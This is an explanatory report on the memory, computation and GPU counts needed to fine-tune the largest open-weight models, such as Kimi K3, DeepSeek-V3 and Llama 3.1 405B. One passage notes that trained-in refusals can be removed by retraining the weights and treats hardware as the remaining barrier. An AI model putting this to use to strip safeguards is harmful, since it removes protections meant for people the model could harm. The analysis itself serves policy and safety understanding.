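# Is hardware still a barrier to modifying the largest open-weight AI models?

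## What does it mean to modify a very large open-weight model?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. The parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that determine what the model does. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares them to billions or trillions of dials, which an algorithm adjusts during training until the system can predict text. These numbers hold most of what a language model has learned. American laboratories generally keep the weights of their best models on private servers. Once a developer posts a model's weights publicly, "anyone with sufficient hardware" can run the model privately or customise it.

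The largest open models have grown about sevenfold in two years, from the 405 billion parameters of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 to the 2.8 trillion of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Over the same period, developers learned to store each parameter in far less space, so it is not obvious how many people the hardware requirement still excludes.

An "open-weight" release includes less than an "open-source" one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases, and none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. This omission matters a good deal for understanding how a model was made but little for modifying it, because whoever modifies the model supplies new data for the further training.

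### The files and the memory

A user downloads a checkpoint, which is a set of files containing every weight, plus some small files that describe how the weights fit together. The download page of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 96 weight files, most of them about 17 GB. The software developer Simon Willison put the total at 1.56 TB (Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). That fits on an ordinary 2 TB disk, but a disk is far too slow to supply the weights when a computer has to calculate with them.

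Models normally run on graphics processors (GPUs), with their weights in GPU memory, the fast but limited memory mounted beside the processor. An H200, one of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, has 141 GB, according to *GLM-5.3* from the hardware calculator APXML. A node, meaning one server, usually has eight GPUs joined by fast links, so an H200 node has 1,128 GB. The server also has host memory, the ordinary RAM attached to its CPU. Host memory is cheaper and often larger, but a GPU takes much longer to fetch anything from it. Offloading means keeping part of a model in host memory or on disk and moving it to the GPU when needed. This saves GPU memory but takes more time.

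Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token (the word or fragment of a word that a model reads or writes in one step). The larger open models since then have mostly been mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which store many small sub-networks called experts and use a router to pick a few of them for each token. In Kimi K3, 92 of the 93 layers contain 896 experts each, of which the router picks 16. An MoE model's total parameters are all those it stores, and its active parameters are those it uses for one token.

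Using only some experts for each token reduces calculation but not storage, because the next token may need different experts. Mistral Large 3, from the French company Mistral, uses about 41 billion parameters per token, but the system running it still needs access to all 675 billion, according to a guide by the software vendor Verdent. Storage is even harder to save during training, because a batch contains thousands of tokens that together use most of the experts.

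Early accounts of Kimi K3 disagreed about how many of its parameters are active. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, written before the weights were released, estimated 50 billion. The estimate probably came from taking 16/896 of 2.8 trillion, which gives exactly 50 billion. But this calculation leaves out the parts of the model that process every token regardless of which experts the router picks, including the attention layers and two shared experts. Moonshot AI gives 104 billion, as does *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), whose analysis uses the released configuration.

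### Bits per weight

A checkpoint's size in bytes is its number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. At 16 bits, long the usual precision, Llama's 405 billion parameters take 810 GB. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. Using 8 bits halves the size, and using 4 bits quarters it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in November 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, takes 5.6 TB at 16 bits and 1.4 TB at 4 bits. The Chinese technology reporter 问舟 (2026) gives these figures in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* and notes the gap between being able to download a model and being able to run it. Even the 4-bit version is far too big for a single machine with consumer graphics cards.

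Quantization rounds a model's weights. Four bits can encode only sixteen values, so 4-bit formats of this kind give each small block of weights its own scale factor. In MXFP4, the format Kimi K3 uses, 32 weights share one 8-bit scale, which brings the total to 4.25 bits per weight. The scales explain most of the gap between the 1.4 TB calculated at 4 bits per weight and the 1.56 TB download. Moonshot's published dimensions imply that the experts hold about 2.72 trillion parameters, which take 1.45 TB at 4.25 bits. The remaining 60 billion or so would add a little over 0.1 TB at 16 bits.

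Rounding a finished model's weights can also make it worse, particularly if it reasons at length before answering. *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* describes Moonshot AI's remedy, quantization-aware training, in which the model works with the rounded weights during the later stages of training and adapts to them. Moonshot applied this to the experts of Kimi K2 Thinking, in a 4-bit integer format, and then to Kimi K3. Developers release the weights of such models in 4 bits, called the native precision, and may never release a 16-bit original.

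The number of bits used to store each weight can determine which machines can run a model. Mistral says Large 3 can run on a single node at 8 bits with H200s or the newer B200s, or at 4 bits with the older H100s or A100s. The weights take 675 GB at 8 bits, slightly more than the 640 GB of memory on eight 80 GB H100s, but they fit easily at 4 bits, where they take about 340 GB.

These are the largest open-weight models up to December 2026, with Llama and DeepSeek-V3 for comparison. An asterisk marks a size calculated from the number of parameters and the bits per parameter. The actual download is usually somewhat larger.

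| Model | Weights released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Native precision | Download size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion (dense) | 16-bit | 810 GB* |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 8-bit | 671 GB* |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 8-bit | 959 GB |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 4-bit experts | over 500 GB* |
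| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 4-bit experts, mostly 8-bit elsewhere | over 800 GB* |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 4-bit (MXFP4) | 1.56 TB |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | August 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | not given on the model card | 1.2 TB at 4 bits, 4.8 TB at 16 bits* |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 16-bit | 1.5 TB* |
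| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | tagged 8-bit | 1.4 TB at 4 bits* |

The parameter counts are headline figures, mostly the developers' own, from sources including *Kimi K2* (2025), DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. The Chinese company Z.ai gives 744 billion for the GLM-5 family, while SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* reports 753 billion stored weights in the checkpoint. The size of Kimi K2 is again Willison's measurement (Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*). Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* has an 8-bit tag, but its weights may be 4-bit, because the hosting site Hugging Face puts the same tag on 4-bit weights packed two to a byte.

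GLM-5.3 is an awkward case. It has little more than a quarter of Kimi K3's parameters and a download of nearly the same size.

Some other models come close. Mistral Large 4, whose weights Mistral released on 29 October 2026, has 1 trillion parameters (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, has 952 billion. Few people use models this large. According to a Hugging Face report summarised in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), models above 100 billion parameters account for 1% of downloads of models whose size is known, and models below 1 billion account for 83%.

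### Three ways to change the numbers

Most of a model's weights are arranged in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Any modification replaces a matrix W with W plus some change. Methods differ in how they find the change and in how many numbers the machine must store while finding it.

Full fine-tuning is further training that updates every weight in the model. The software runs the model on a batch of examples, compares its outputs with the desired ones, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the difference. It then repeats this with the next batch. Because nothing restricts how the weights can change, this is the most powerful method. It also needs the most memory, because the machine stores several extra numbers for every weight, which brings the total to a multiple of the model's own size.

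LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves W as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The modified matrix is W + BA. In a toy case with three rows and three columns:

```
W  = | 2  1  0 |      B = | 1 |      A = | 0.5  0  -1 |
     | 0  3  1 |          | 0 |
     | 1  0  2 |          | 2 |

BA = | 0.5  0  -1 |      W + BA = | 2.5  1  -1 |
     | 0    0   0 |               | 0    3   1 |
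     | 1    0  -2 |               | 2    0   0 |
```

In this example, LoRA trains six numbers, the entries of B and A, while full fine-tuning would train nine. The reduction is small here, but it grows with the size of the matrix. A matrix with d rows and k columns has d × k entries, and LoRA trains r × (d + k) numbers, where r, the rank, is the width of the thin matrices. One expert matrix in Kimi K3 measures about 3,584 by 3,072 and has 11 million entries. At rank 16, LoRA trains 106,496 numbers for it, or about 1%.

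The saving has two limits. First, BA cannot be just any matrix. In the toy case, every row is a multiple of (0.5, 0, −1), and a higher rank loosens this restriction without removing it. Second, and more important for hardware, every training example still has to pass through W, so the original weights must be stored somewhere the GPUs can access. LoRA shrinks only what training adds on top of the model.

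LoRA combines well with quantization. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* describes a system that leaves the 4-bit weights exactly as Moonshot shipped them. For an input x, the system calculates B(Ax) separately at 16 bits and adds it to the output of the 4-bit matrix, so the fine adjustments are never rounded to 4 bits.

Weight editing changes a model without a training run. The editor takes measurements while the model runs, uses them to calculate what certain weights should be, and overwrites those weights. Researchers have used this approach for narrow corrections, such as replacing one outdated fact. Because editing doesn't require repeated rounds of adjustment or extra stored numbers for each weight, its hardware needs can be much closer to those of running the model, or even lower. The drawback is that the editor must know what to change, whereas in training this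 is learned from examples.

Organisations already routinely modify models of this size. The Hugging Face report found that most open models above 100 billion parameters released by American organisations in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. However, the count includes quantized copies, format conversions and versions adapted to particular chips as well as fine-tuned models, so it does not show how many involved training.

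### Why hardware became the barrier in question

A company that runs a model on its own servers can guard against misuse by screening requests, filtering answers and closing accounts. A downloaded model comes with none of these controls, only the refusal behaviour that the developer trained into the weights. "Safeguards" here means that behaviour alone. Refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so anyone who can retrain those weights can train the refusals out, as researchers have shown on many open models.

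Licences do little to prevent this. Moonshot released Kimi K2 under the permissive MIT licence with one added condition, that very large commercial users display the model's name. Developers also cannot recall the weights once others have copied them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai postponed the release of the model's weights for two weeks of safety evaluation because of its hacking skills. Such a delay is about the last control a developer has. Because the weights are free and the refusals can be removed, the remaining expense is hardware, which also takes skill to use.

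Whether that expense stops someone depends on their resources. Determined actors, meaning people or groups willing to spend money, weeks of work or both to change a model, differ enormously in the resources they have.

The poorest of them is an individual with one workstation that has one or a few graphics cards and, at the high end, several hundred gigabytes of host memory or more. A top consumer card has 32 GB of GPU memory, and Kimi K3 is about 49 times that size. But this person can let the machine run for weeks.

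A small group with a few thousand dollars owns no data-centre hardware but can rent some by the hour. It may briefly have as much GPU memory as a well-equipped laboratory, but every failed attempt uses up part of its budget.

An organisation with a cluster, such as a company, university or government agency, has many nodes on a fast network and staff who have trained models before. It can hold any model in the table in GPU memory, and a large cluster can hold several copies. Modifying a model mainly uses staff time and GPUs that could be doing other work.

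## How much memory and computation does the change require?

Full fine-tuning takes about eight times as much memory as a model's 16-bit weights. *ZeRO*, a 2019 paper by Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues at Microsoft, gives the standard count. One of its examples is GPT-2, whose 1.5 billion parameters take 3 GB. Training it takes at least 24 GB, and temporary data from training pushed the total past the capacity of a 32 GB GPU.

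### Sixteen bytes per parameter

Each training step has two passes. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of examples. In the backward pass, the software works back through the layers to compute a gradient for every weight, a number that shows whether to raise or lower the weight and how sharply the model's error responds to the change.

The simplest rule would subtract a small multiple of the gradient from the weight. Most developers instead use an optimizer called Adam, which keeps two running averages for each weight: the momentum, which averages recent gradients, and the variance, which averages their squares. Adam moves each weight by roughly

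```
learning rate × momentum / √variance
```

A weight therefore moves steadily if its gradients keep the same sign and hardly moves if the sign keeps changing. Each step uses both averages from the step before, so the machine has to store them.

Mixed-precision training also needs memory for a 32-bit copy of every weight. GPUs do most of the calculation with 16-bit numbers, which is faster, but a single update is often too small to change a weight once the result is rounded to 16 bits. For example, in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for training, the possible values around 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart. Adding an update of 0.00001 to a weight of 0.01 and rounding therefore gives 0.01 again, even after a thousand such updates. The optimizer keeps the 32-bit copy so that these small updates can accumulate.

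| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Weight, at 16 bits | 2 |
| Gradient, at 16 bits | 2 |
| Copy of the weight, at 32 bits | 4 |
| Adam's momentum, at 32 bits | 4 |
| Adam's variance, at 32 bits | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

The last three items, the optimizer state, make up three quarters of the total. Researchers still use this count as a convention, for example in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026). For an MoE model, the count applies to the total parameters, because full fine-tuning updates all the experts.

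| Model | Weights | Gradients | Optimizer state | Total | Minimum number of 80 GB GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.81 TB | 0.81 TB | 4.9 TB | 6.5 TB | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | 1.3 TB | 1.3 TB | 8.1 TB | 10.7 TB | 135 |
| Kimi K3 (2.8T) | 5.6 TB | 5.6 TB | 33.6 TB | 44.8 TB | 560 |

With 141 GB H200s, the minimums fall to 46, 77 and 318. Kimi K3's small download doesn't reduce the memory needed, because this method first expands the 4-bit weights to 16 bits.

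Dividing the total by the memory of one GPU assumes that the GPUs can share the load evenly. But in the simplest form of multi-GPU training, every GPU holds a complete copy of the weights, gradients and optimizer state, and works on different examples. Rajbhandari and colleagues instead gave each GPU only a slice of all three and had it fetch the other slices when needed. Splitting them across 64 GPUs cuts each GPU's share by a factor of 64 but increases communication by 50%.

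The figure of 16 bytes per parameter varies with the precision of the stored values. DeepSeek stored Adam's two averages at 16 bits without a noticeable loss of quality, but kept the gradients at 32 (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (Zhang and Su, 2025) combines these choices with 16-bit weights, which makes 14 bytes per parameter, or 9.4 TB for all of DeepSeek-V3. Meta accumulated Llama's gradients at 32 bits (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024), which would bring the count to 18 bytes per parameter and Llama's total to 7.3 TB. These variations change the number of GPUs by about an eighth in either direction.

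### LoRA's smaller budget

LoRA needs the full 16 bytes only for each number it trains. The fixed weights need no stored gradients, averages or 32-bit copy, but they still take up nearly all of the memory.

| Model | Fixed weights at 16 bits | 80 GB GPUs | Fixed weights at 8 bits | 80 GB GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 810 GB | 11 | 405 GB | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.3 TB | 17 | 671 GB | 9 |
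| Kimi K3 | 5.6 TB | 70 | 2.8 TB | 35 |

Kimi K3's own 4-bit files would fit on 20 such GPUs.

The data company Snowflake published detailed memory calculations for fine-tuning Llama with LoRA. Its engineers used matrices of rank 64 throughout the model, with about 2.5 billion trained numbers in total, or 0.6% of the model's size. At 16 bytes each, these take 40 GB. A GPU holding all the fixed weights would need 825 GB at 16 bits or 417 GB at 8 bits. Splitting the 8-bit weights across eight GPUs reduced this to 60 GB per GPU.

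The added matrices can take more memory in an MoE model because there are so many separate matrices to attach them to. Kimi K3 has about 247,000 expert matrices. Adding rank-16 matrices to all of them would mean training 26 billion numbers, which would take about 420 GB, more than a quarter of the size of the download. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes dividing the overall rank by the number of active experts to set the rank for each expert. For Kimi K3, this would reduce the rank for each expert from 16 to 1 and the memory from about 420 GB to 26 GB.

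Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models, varying LoRA's rank from 1 to 512, and found that the two did equally well on small and medium-sized datasets. LoRA fell behind when the data exceeded what its added matrices could store, and when the researchers attached them only to the attention layers.

A rough calculation suggests that a small job is far below the storage limit. Thinking Machines estimates that training text contains about 1 bit of information per token and that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter. A million tokens would then need at most 500,000 trained parameters, and Snowflake's setup had 5,000 times as many. But the experiments used models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 30B, so they are only indirect evidence about models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

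### Activations

The budgets so far omit activations, the intermediate results the model produces while processing an example. The backward pass needs them because a weight's gradient depends on the input the weight received. Unlike the other items, activations take up more memory as the model processes more text at once.

Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, derived a formula for one layer, assuming 16-bit storage:

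```
bytes per layer = s × b × h × (34 + 5 × a × s / h)
```

Here s is the number of tokens in each example, b is the number of examples processed together, h is the width of the model (how many numbers represent each token), and a is the number of attention heads, the parallel units that relate tokens to one another. The 34 comes mostly from the inputs to each matrix multiplication, so that part of the total doubles when the text doubles in length. The other part comes from attention, where each head calculates a score for every pair of tokens, so doubling the length quadruples the number of scores.

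Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, a width of 16,384 and 128 heads. The formula describes a slightly older layer design, but it gives the right order of magnitude for a single example:

| What the machine stores | 1,024 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 156 GB | 6.0 TB |
| All except the attention scores | 72 GB | 575 GB |
| Only the input to each layer | 4 GB | 34 GB |

An example of 8,192 tokens could therefore almost double the memory needed for full fine-tuning, but the machine can avoid this by discarding activations and recalculating them during the backward pass. Recalculating only the attention scores saves a great deal of memory. Korthikanti and colleagues put the extra computation at 2.7% for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and 1.6% for a model with 530 billion parameters. Widely used attention software such as FlashAttention also avoids storing the scores.

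Full recomputation, in the bottom row, saves much more memory but repeats the whole forward pass, and Korthikanti and colleagues measured 30–40% more training time. The machine must also hold in memory all the activations of whichever layer it is recomputing. For about 1,000 tokens, Snowflake estimated 4 GB for the saved inputs, 3 GB for that one layer and 5.5 GB for the final layer, which turns the model's output into a probability for each possible token.

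MoE models have an advantage in activation memory. DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters than Llama, but it is only 7,168 wide and has 61 layers, so saving one input per layer takes about 0.9 GB for 1,024 tokens. The extra parameters are in experts that aren't used for a given token, so they produce no activations for it.

Training on shorter examples also reduces the memory needed for activations, as does processing examples one at a time and adding up the gradients before each update. Activation memory is therefore fairly easy to control, and the 16 bytes per parameter remain the main problem.

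Fragmentation, which leaves free memory in pieces too small to use, and communication buffers also take up memory. Zhang and Su put fragmentation at 5–30% of what the software allocates and the buffers at 0.8–2 GB per GPU. The minimum of 81 GPUs for Llama leaves no space for either, because 81 GPUs with 80 GB each have exactly enough memory for the 6,480 GB of weights, gradients and optimizer state. Reserving a fifth of each GPU's memory would raise the three minimums to 102, 168 and 700 GPUs.

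### Six operations per parameter and token

The amount of calculation follows from what happens to one weight when the model trains on one token. In the forward pass, the GPU multiplies the weight by an input and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations. The backward pass involves two more multiply-and-add pairs, one to carry the error back to the previous layer and one to find the weight's own gradient. Altogether:

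```
operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens
```

Only active parameters count, because a token requires no calculation in the experts it skips. Developers use the same rule when training MoE models from scratch, as in *ÜberWeb* (2026). The formula omits the calculations that compare tokens within attention. These added about 2% in the main training stage described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), but they can add far more with long texts.

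LoRA skips the last of the three pairs of operations for the fixed weights, leaving four operations instead of six. The added matrices need a few operations of their own, so Thinking Machines put the total at slightly more than two thirds of the computation for full fine-tuning.

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on one million tokens, such as 2,000 examples of 500 tokens each, and each GPU achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Meta measured 3.8 to 4.3 × 10¹⁴ on H100s while training Llama, or about 40% of the chip's theoretical peak. Newer chips have higher peaks, but actual speeds haven't always risen as much. The Beam team reached 21% of the peak on NVIDIA's B300, or 4.7 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

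| Model | Active parameters | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Full fine-tuning on the minimum number of 80 GB GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 1.7 GPU-hours | 1.1 GPU-hours | 75 seconds on 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 0.15 GPU-hours | 0.10 GPU-hours | 4 seconds on 135 |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 0.43 GPU-hours | 0.29 GPU-hours | 3 seconds on 560 |

For a small job, the obstacle to full fine-tuning of Kimi K3 is memory. A single GPU could do the arithmetic in 26 minutes if it had enough memory. Because it doesn't, the job takes 560 GPUs, each computing for about three seconds.

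Mixture-of-experts (MoE) designs have widened the gap between memory and computation requirements. Kimi K3 needs about seven times as much memory as Llama 3.1 405B but a quarter as much computation.

Larger jobs require a lot of computation. Training Llama on a billion tokens would take about 1,700 GPU-hours, or 21 hours on 81 GPUs. But a developer's own fine-tuning can take much less computation than the original training. DeepSeek used 2.8 million GPU-hours to train DeepSeek-V3, of which only 5,000 went to post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

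Slower training can also make up for a lack of GPU memory. KVCache-AI's *KTransformers Fine-Tuning × LLaMA-Factory Integration* reports LoRA training at 40 tokens a second with most of DeepSeek-V3 in host memory. At that speed, training on a million tokens would take about seven hours.

### What the estimate leaves out

The formula counts useful arithmetic and assumes the GPUs do it at a well-tuned speed. Its estimate is about right for a large, expertly run cluster. DeepSeek needed 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, or 0.18 per million, compared with the formula's estimate of 0.15.

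Smaller setups are less efficient. Snowflake trained Llama 3.1 405B with LoRA on 20 million tokens in roughly 24 hours on eight H100s, or four hours on sixteen. That is 9.6 and 3.2 GPU-hours per million tokens, compared with the formula's estimate of 1.1. Part of the difference comes from recomputing activations, which adds another forward pass and so raises LoRA's four operations to six and the estimate to 1.7. Most of the gap between the two runs probably comes from memory, because the engineers had to offload some of the weights with eight GPUs but not with sixteen.

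Communication between GPUs can be the largest omission. DeepSeek's GPUs exchanged data at 160 GB a second within a node, but at only 50 GB a second between nodes. An MoE model has to send each token to the GPUs that hold its experts, so DeepSeek limited every token to four nodes to reduce this traffic. When Rajbhandari and colleagues split the layers of a 40-billion-parameter model across two nodes in 2019, the GPUs ran at less than 5% of their peak speed. GPUs also sit idle until others finish an earlier stage. And in a small batch, each expert receives few tokens. With 4,096 tokens, an expert in Kimi K3 gets 73 on average, so the GPU may spend more time fetching the expert's weights than calculating with them.

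Only very large losses of this kind would change the conclusion about small jobs. Even at an eighth of the assumed speed, the Llama job would take 14 GPU-hours, or about ten minutes on 81 GPUs.

Failed runs add to the computation required. Hardware breakdowns mostly affect long training runs on huge clusters, such as Meta's, where faulty GPUs interrupted the training of Llama 148 times. Someone fine-tuning for the first time is more likely to run out of memory or choose a bad learning rate. In Thinking Machines' experiments, the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so settings that work for one method can fail with the other. Twenty attempts at full fine-tuning in the Llama example would still take only 34 GPU-hours of arithmetic, but each attempt needs all 81 GPUs at once.

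## How many data-centre GPUs have people used in practice?

Published LoRA runs on models of 400 to 750 billion parameters have used 8 to 32 data-centre GPUs, and full fine-tuning runs have used 96 to 256. A LoRA run on the much larger Kimi K3 used 64. Memory needs are only part of the reason for these numbers. Engineers also add GPUs to finish sooner, and some ways of splitting a model across GPUs use far more memory than others.

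### Splitting a model across GPUs

Sharded data parallelism is the slicing method that Rajbhandari and colleagues introduced as ZeRO. PyTorch, the most common training software, has its own version called FSDP. When the calculation reaches a layer, the GPUs exchange their slices of its weights, and each GPU assembles the whole layer, uses it and discards it. They repeat this in the backward pass and then combine their gradients.

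This method has two limits. First, each GPU must briefly hold an entire layer. Prime Intellect's *RL at 1T Scale* gives the case of a model with 800 billion parameters in 78 layers. At 32 bits, one layer takes about 40 GB, so a GPU that fetches the next layer while calculating with the current one needs 80 GB. Second, every GPU needs its own training example, so adding GPUs makes the batch larger. In *Hermes 3 Technical Report*, Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang (2024) used 128 GPUs to train Llama 3.1 405B, which meant a batch of 128. They concluded that future runs of this size would probably have to combine sharding with another method.

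Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across GPUs. Each GPU multiplies the input by its part of the matrix, and then the GPUs combine their partial results. They do this in every layer, and none can continue until the exchange finishes, so engineers usually prefer to keep tensor parallelism inside one node.

Pipeline parallelism gives each group of GPUs a different run of consecutive layers. Each group passes on only its output for each token, which is far less data than the weights. LMSYS divided Kimi K3's 93 layers into eight stages to process long prompts, and 91% of the time spent passing data between stages overlapped with calculation. In training, though, the later stages are idle at first, and the earlier ones then wait for the backward pass to reach them.

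DeepSeek used expert parallelism, which keeps the experts on different GPUs and sends the tokens to them. Prime Intellect found that PyTorch's standard routine for this worked well within a node but slowed sharply when the experts were spread over several nodes. A specialised library was much faster across nodes.

Engineers may also split each very long text across GPUs, which is called context or sequence parallelism. At 131,000 tokens, Prime Intellect's activations took more memory than the model's parameters.

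Large runs combine several of these methods. *Optimizing Reinforcement Learning at Trillion-Parameter Scale* (Jiang, 2026) describes a layout for training Kimi K2 Thinking on 256 GPUs, split into two pipeline stages of 128 GPUs each. Each GPU stores 3 of the 384 experts in every layer of its stage, and tensor parallelism divides the other large matrices 64 ways.

All of these exchanges are much slower between machines than within one. *RL in the Wild* (2025) describes a cluster in which the eight GPUs in each machine communicated at 400 GB a second, but the machines were connected at only 25 GB a second (200 gigabits). At that speed, bringing Llama's 810 GB of 16-bit weights into a machine takes about 32 seconds, and sharded training has to do it twice for every batch. A second cluster in the same study had links eight times as fast, which would cut the time to four seconds. Over a one-gigabit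 office network, it would take nearly two hours. Without fast links between machines, someone with enough GPU memory to train a very large model may therefore still be unable to train it at a practical speed.

Having enough memory in total also doesn't guarantee that a model will fit in a particular set-up. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports that the full DeepSeek-V3 did not fit on 256 GPUs in the FSDP configuration tested. A smaller stand-in took 219 GB per GPU with FSDP and 183 GB with the paper's own method. 256 GPUs large enough to hold 219 GB each have more than 56 TB in total, over five times the 10.7 TB that DeepSeek-V3 needs by the standard count.

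### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the finished answers in examples the developer supplies. The GPUs don't have to generate any text, so the memory needed is close to the total budgeted for weights, optimizer state and activations.

Felafax, a company that builds AI training software, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B with LoRA on one node of eight AMD MI300X GPUs with 192 GB each. The 16-bit weights used about 800 GB of the node's 1,536 GB of memory, and the whole job used about 1,200 GB. Felafax attributes the other 400 GB to the LoRA matrices and their optimizer state. Judging by Snowflake's figures, these should need only about 5 GB at rank 8, so most of the 400 GB was probably temporary data.

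Felafax's engineers had little memory left for text. Each step processed 16 examples of just 64 tokens and took 30 seconds, partly because the faster, compiled version of the program didn't fit in memory. At that rate, training on a million tokens would take eight hours, or about 65 GPU-hours, while the arithmetic alone should take 1.1 GPU-hours.

HPC-AI's *Shocking Release! DeepSeek 671B Fine-Tuning Guide Revealed* lists 24 H100s as the requirement for LoRA on DeepSeek-V3 or its reasoning version, DeepSeek-R1, with 16-bit weights. The weights alone would fill 17 H100s, which rounds up to 24 in nodes of eight. The example settings split the model into three pipeline stages, spread the experts in each stage over eight GPUs, and limit training examples to 256 tokens.

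In May 2025, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, published a recipe for fine-tuning DeepSeek-R1 on two to four nodes of eight H100s each. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Customize DeepSeek-R1 671b model using Amazon SageMaker HyperPod recipes* reproduces it. The worked example uses two nodes to train the model on medical reasoning. It combines LoRA with 4-bit weights, which take about 340 GB and would fit on five H100s. The rest of the two nodes' GPU memory makes room for training examples of about 8,000 tokens, and AWS warns that longer ones may not fit. AWS's engineers also recommend these nodes for their large host memory, which is needed to load the model. Other engineers have used quantized weights to fit LoRA on a single node, with eight H100s for Llama 405B and eight H200s for Kimi K2 Thinking.

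Full fine-tuning takes many more GPUs. ScienceOne-AI's *DeepSeek-V3/R1-617B Full Parameter Fine-Tuning Guide* (2025) describes a cluster of 256 H100s with 80 GB of memory each, spread across 32 servers with 2 TB of host memory each. The guide comes from a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute and the company Beijing Wenge Technology. They trained on about 100,000 examples with a context length of 32,000 tokens.

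The cluster's 20.5 TB of GPU memory was nearly twice the standard estimate for DeepSeek-V3, but both attempts without offloading ran out of memory. The most likely reason is the long examples. With offloading, most of the configurations worked, including one on only 16 servers that used about 30 GB of memory on each GPU. Each intermediate save took 7.4 TB of disk space, and ScienceOne-AI recommends at least 100 TB of fast storage.

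Two versions of Llama 3.1 405B from the company Nous Research show how the amount of data affects the GPU time needed for training. Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang trained Hermes 3 with four passes through 390 million tokens, which took 2,086 GPU-hours, or about 16 hours on 128 H100s. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes training the same base model on 56 billion tokens, which took 71,616 GPU-hours, or more than 15 days on 192 B200s. Hermes 4 needed about 34 times as many GPU-hours, although the two models' weights, gradients and optimizer state take the same amount of memory.

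### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), the developer supplies tasks and a way to score the results. The model writes several attempts at each task, and training makes the better attempts more likely. RL therefore needs both a trainer, which holds the model much as in supervised fine-tuning, and a generator, which runs a copy of the model to write the attempts. After each update, the software must send the new weights to the generator.

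Engineers often use separate GPUs for generating text and training the model. For Tülu 3 405B, a version of Llama from the research institute Ai2, 16 of the 256 GPUs generated text and 240 trained the model. Each round took about 550 seconds for generation, 25 for transferring the weights and 1,500 for training, according to Ai2's *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025). *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that the team stopped after 75 rounds because it ran short of computing resources, while the model's mathematics scores were still rising. If the three stages ran one after another, 75 rounds would take about 43 hours, or 11,000 GPU-hours.

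Generation can also be the slower part, because a model writes its answers one token at a time. *Training DeepSeek 671b* (2025), part of the documentation for the open-source RL package verl, gives timings for DeepSeek on 96 H20s, NVIDIA GPUs with 96 GB each. With answers averaging 1,960 tokens, generation took 1,050 of the 1,700 seconds in each step. According to the documentation, this job needs at least 96 GPUs, and it runs on that few only if each of the 12 nodes has about 1.6 TB of host memory for offloading. The total is 19 TB, twice the GPU memory. The recommended settings halve the offloading fraction at 128 GPUs and reduce it to zero at 256.

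According to Jiang, full RL training of Kimi K2 Thinking without any offloading takes at least 288 A100s with 80 GB each (256 for training and 32 for generation), for texts of up to about 4,000 tokens. The training figure agrees well with the standard count of 16 bytes per parameter, which gives 16.6 TB for the model's 1.04 trillion parameters. The 256 A100s have 20.5 TB, which leaves about a fifth of their memory for everything else.

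Prime Intellect used 28 nodes of H200s, presumably 224 GPUs, to train GLM-5 on software-engineering tasks with up to 131,000 tokens of text. Each training step took less than five minutes, although some attempts at such tasks take hours. So that training doesn't have to wait for these attempts to finish, the generator continues with slightly outdated weights and switches to the new ones partway through an attempt.

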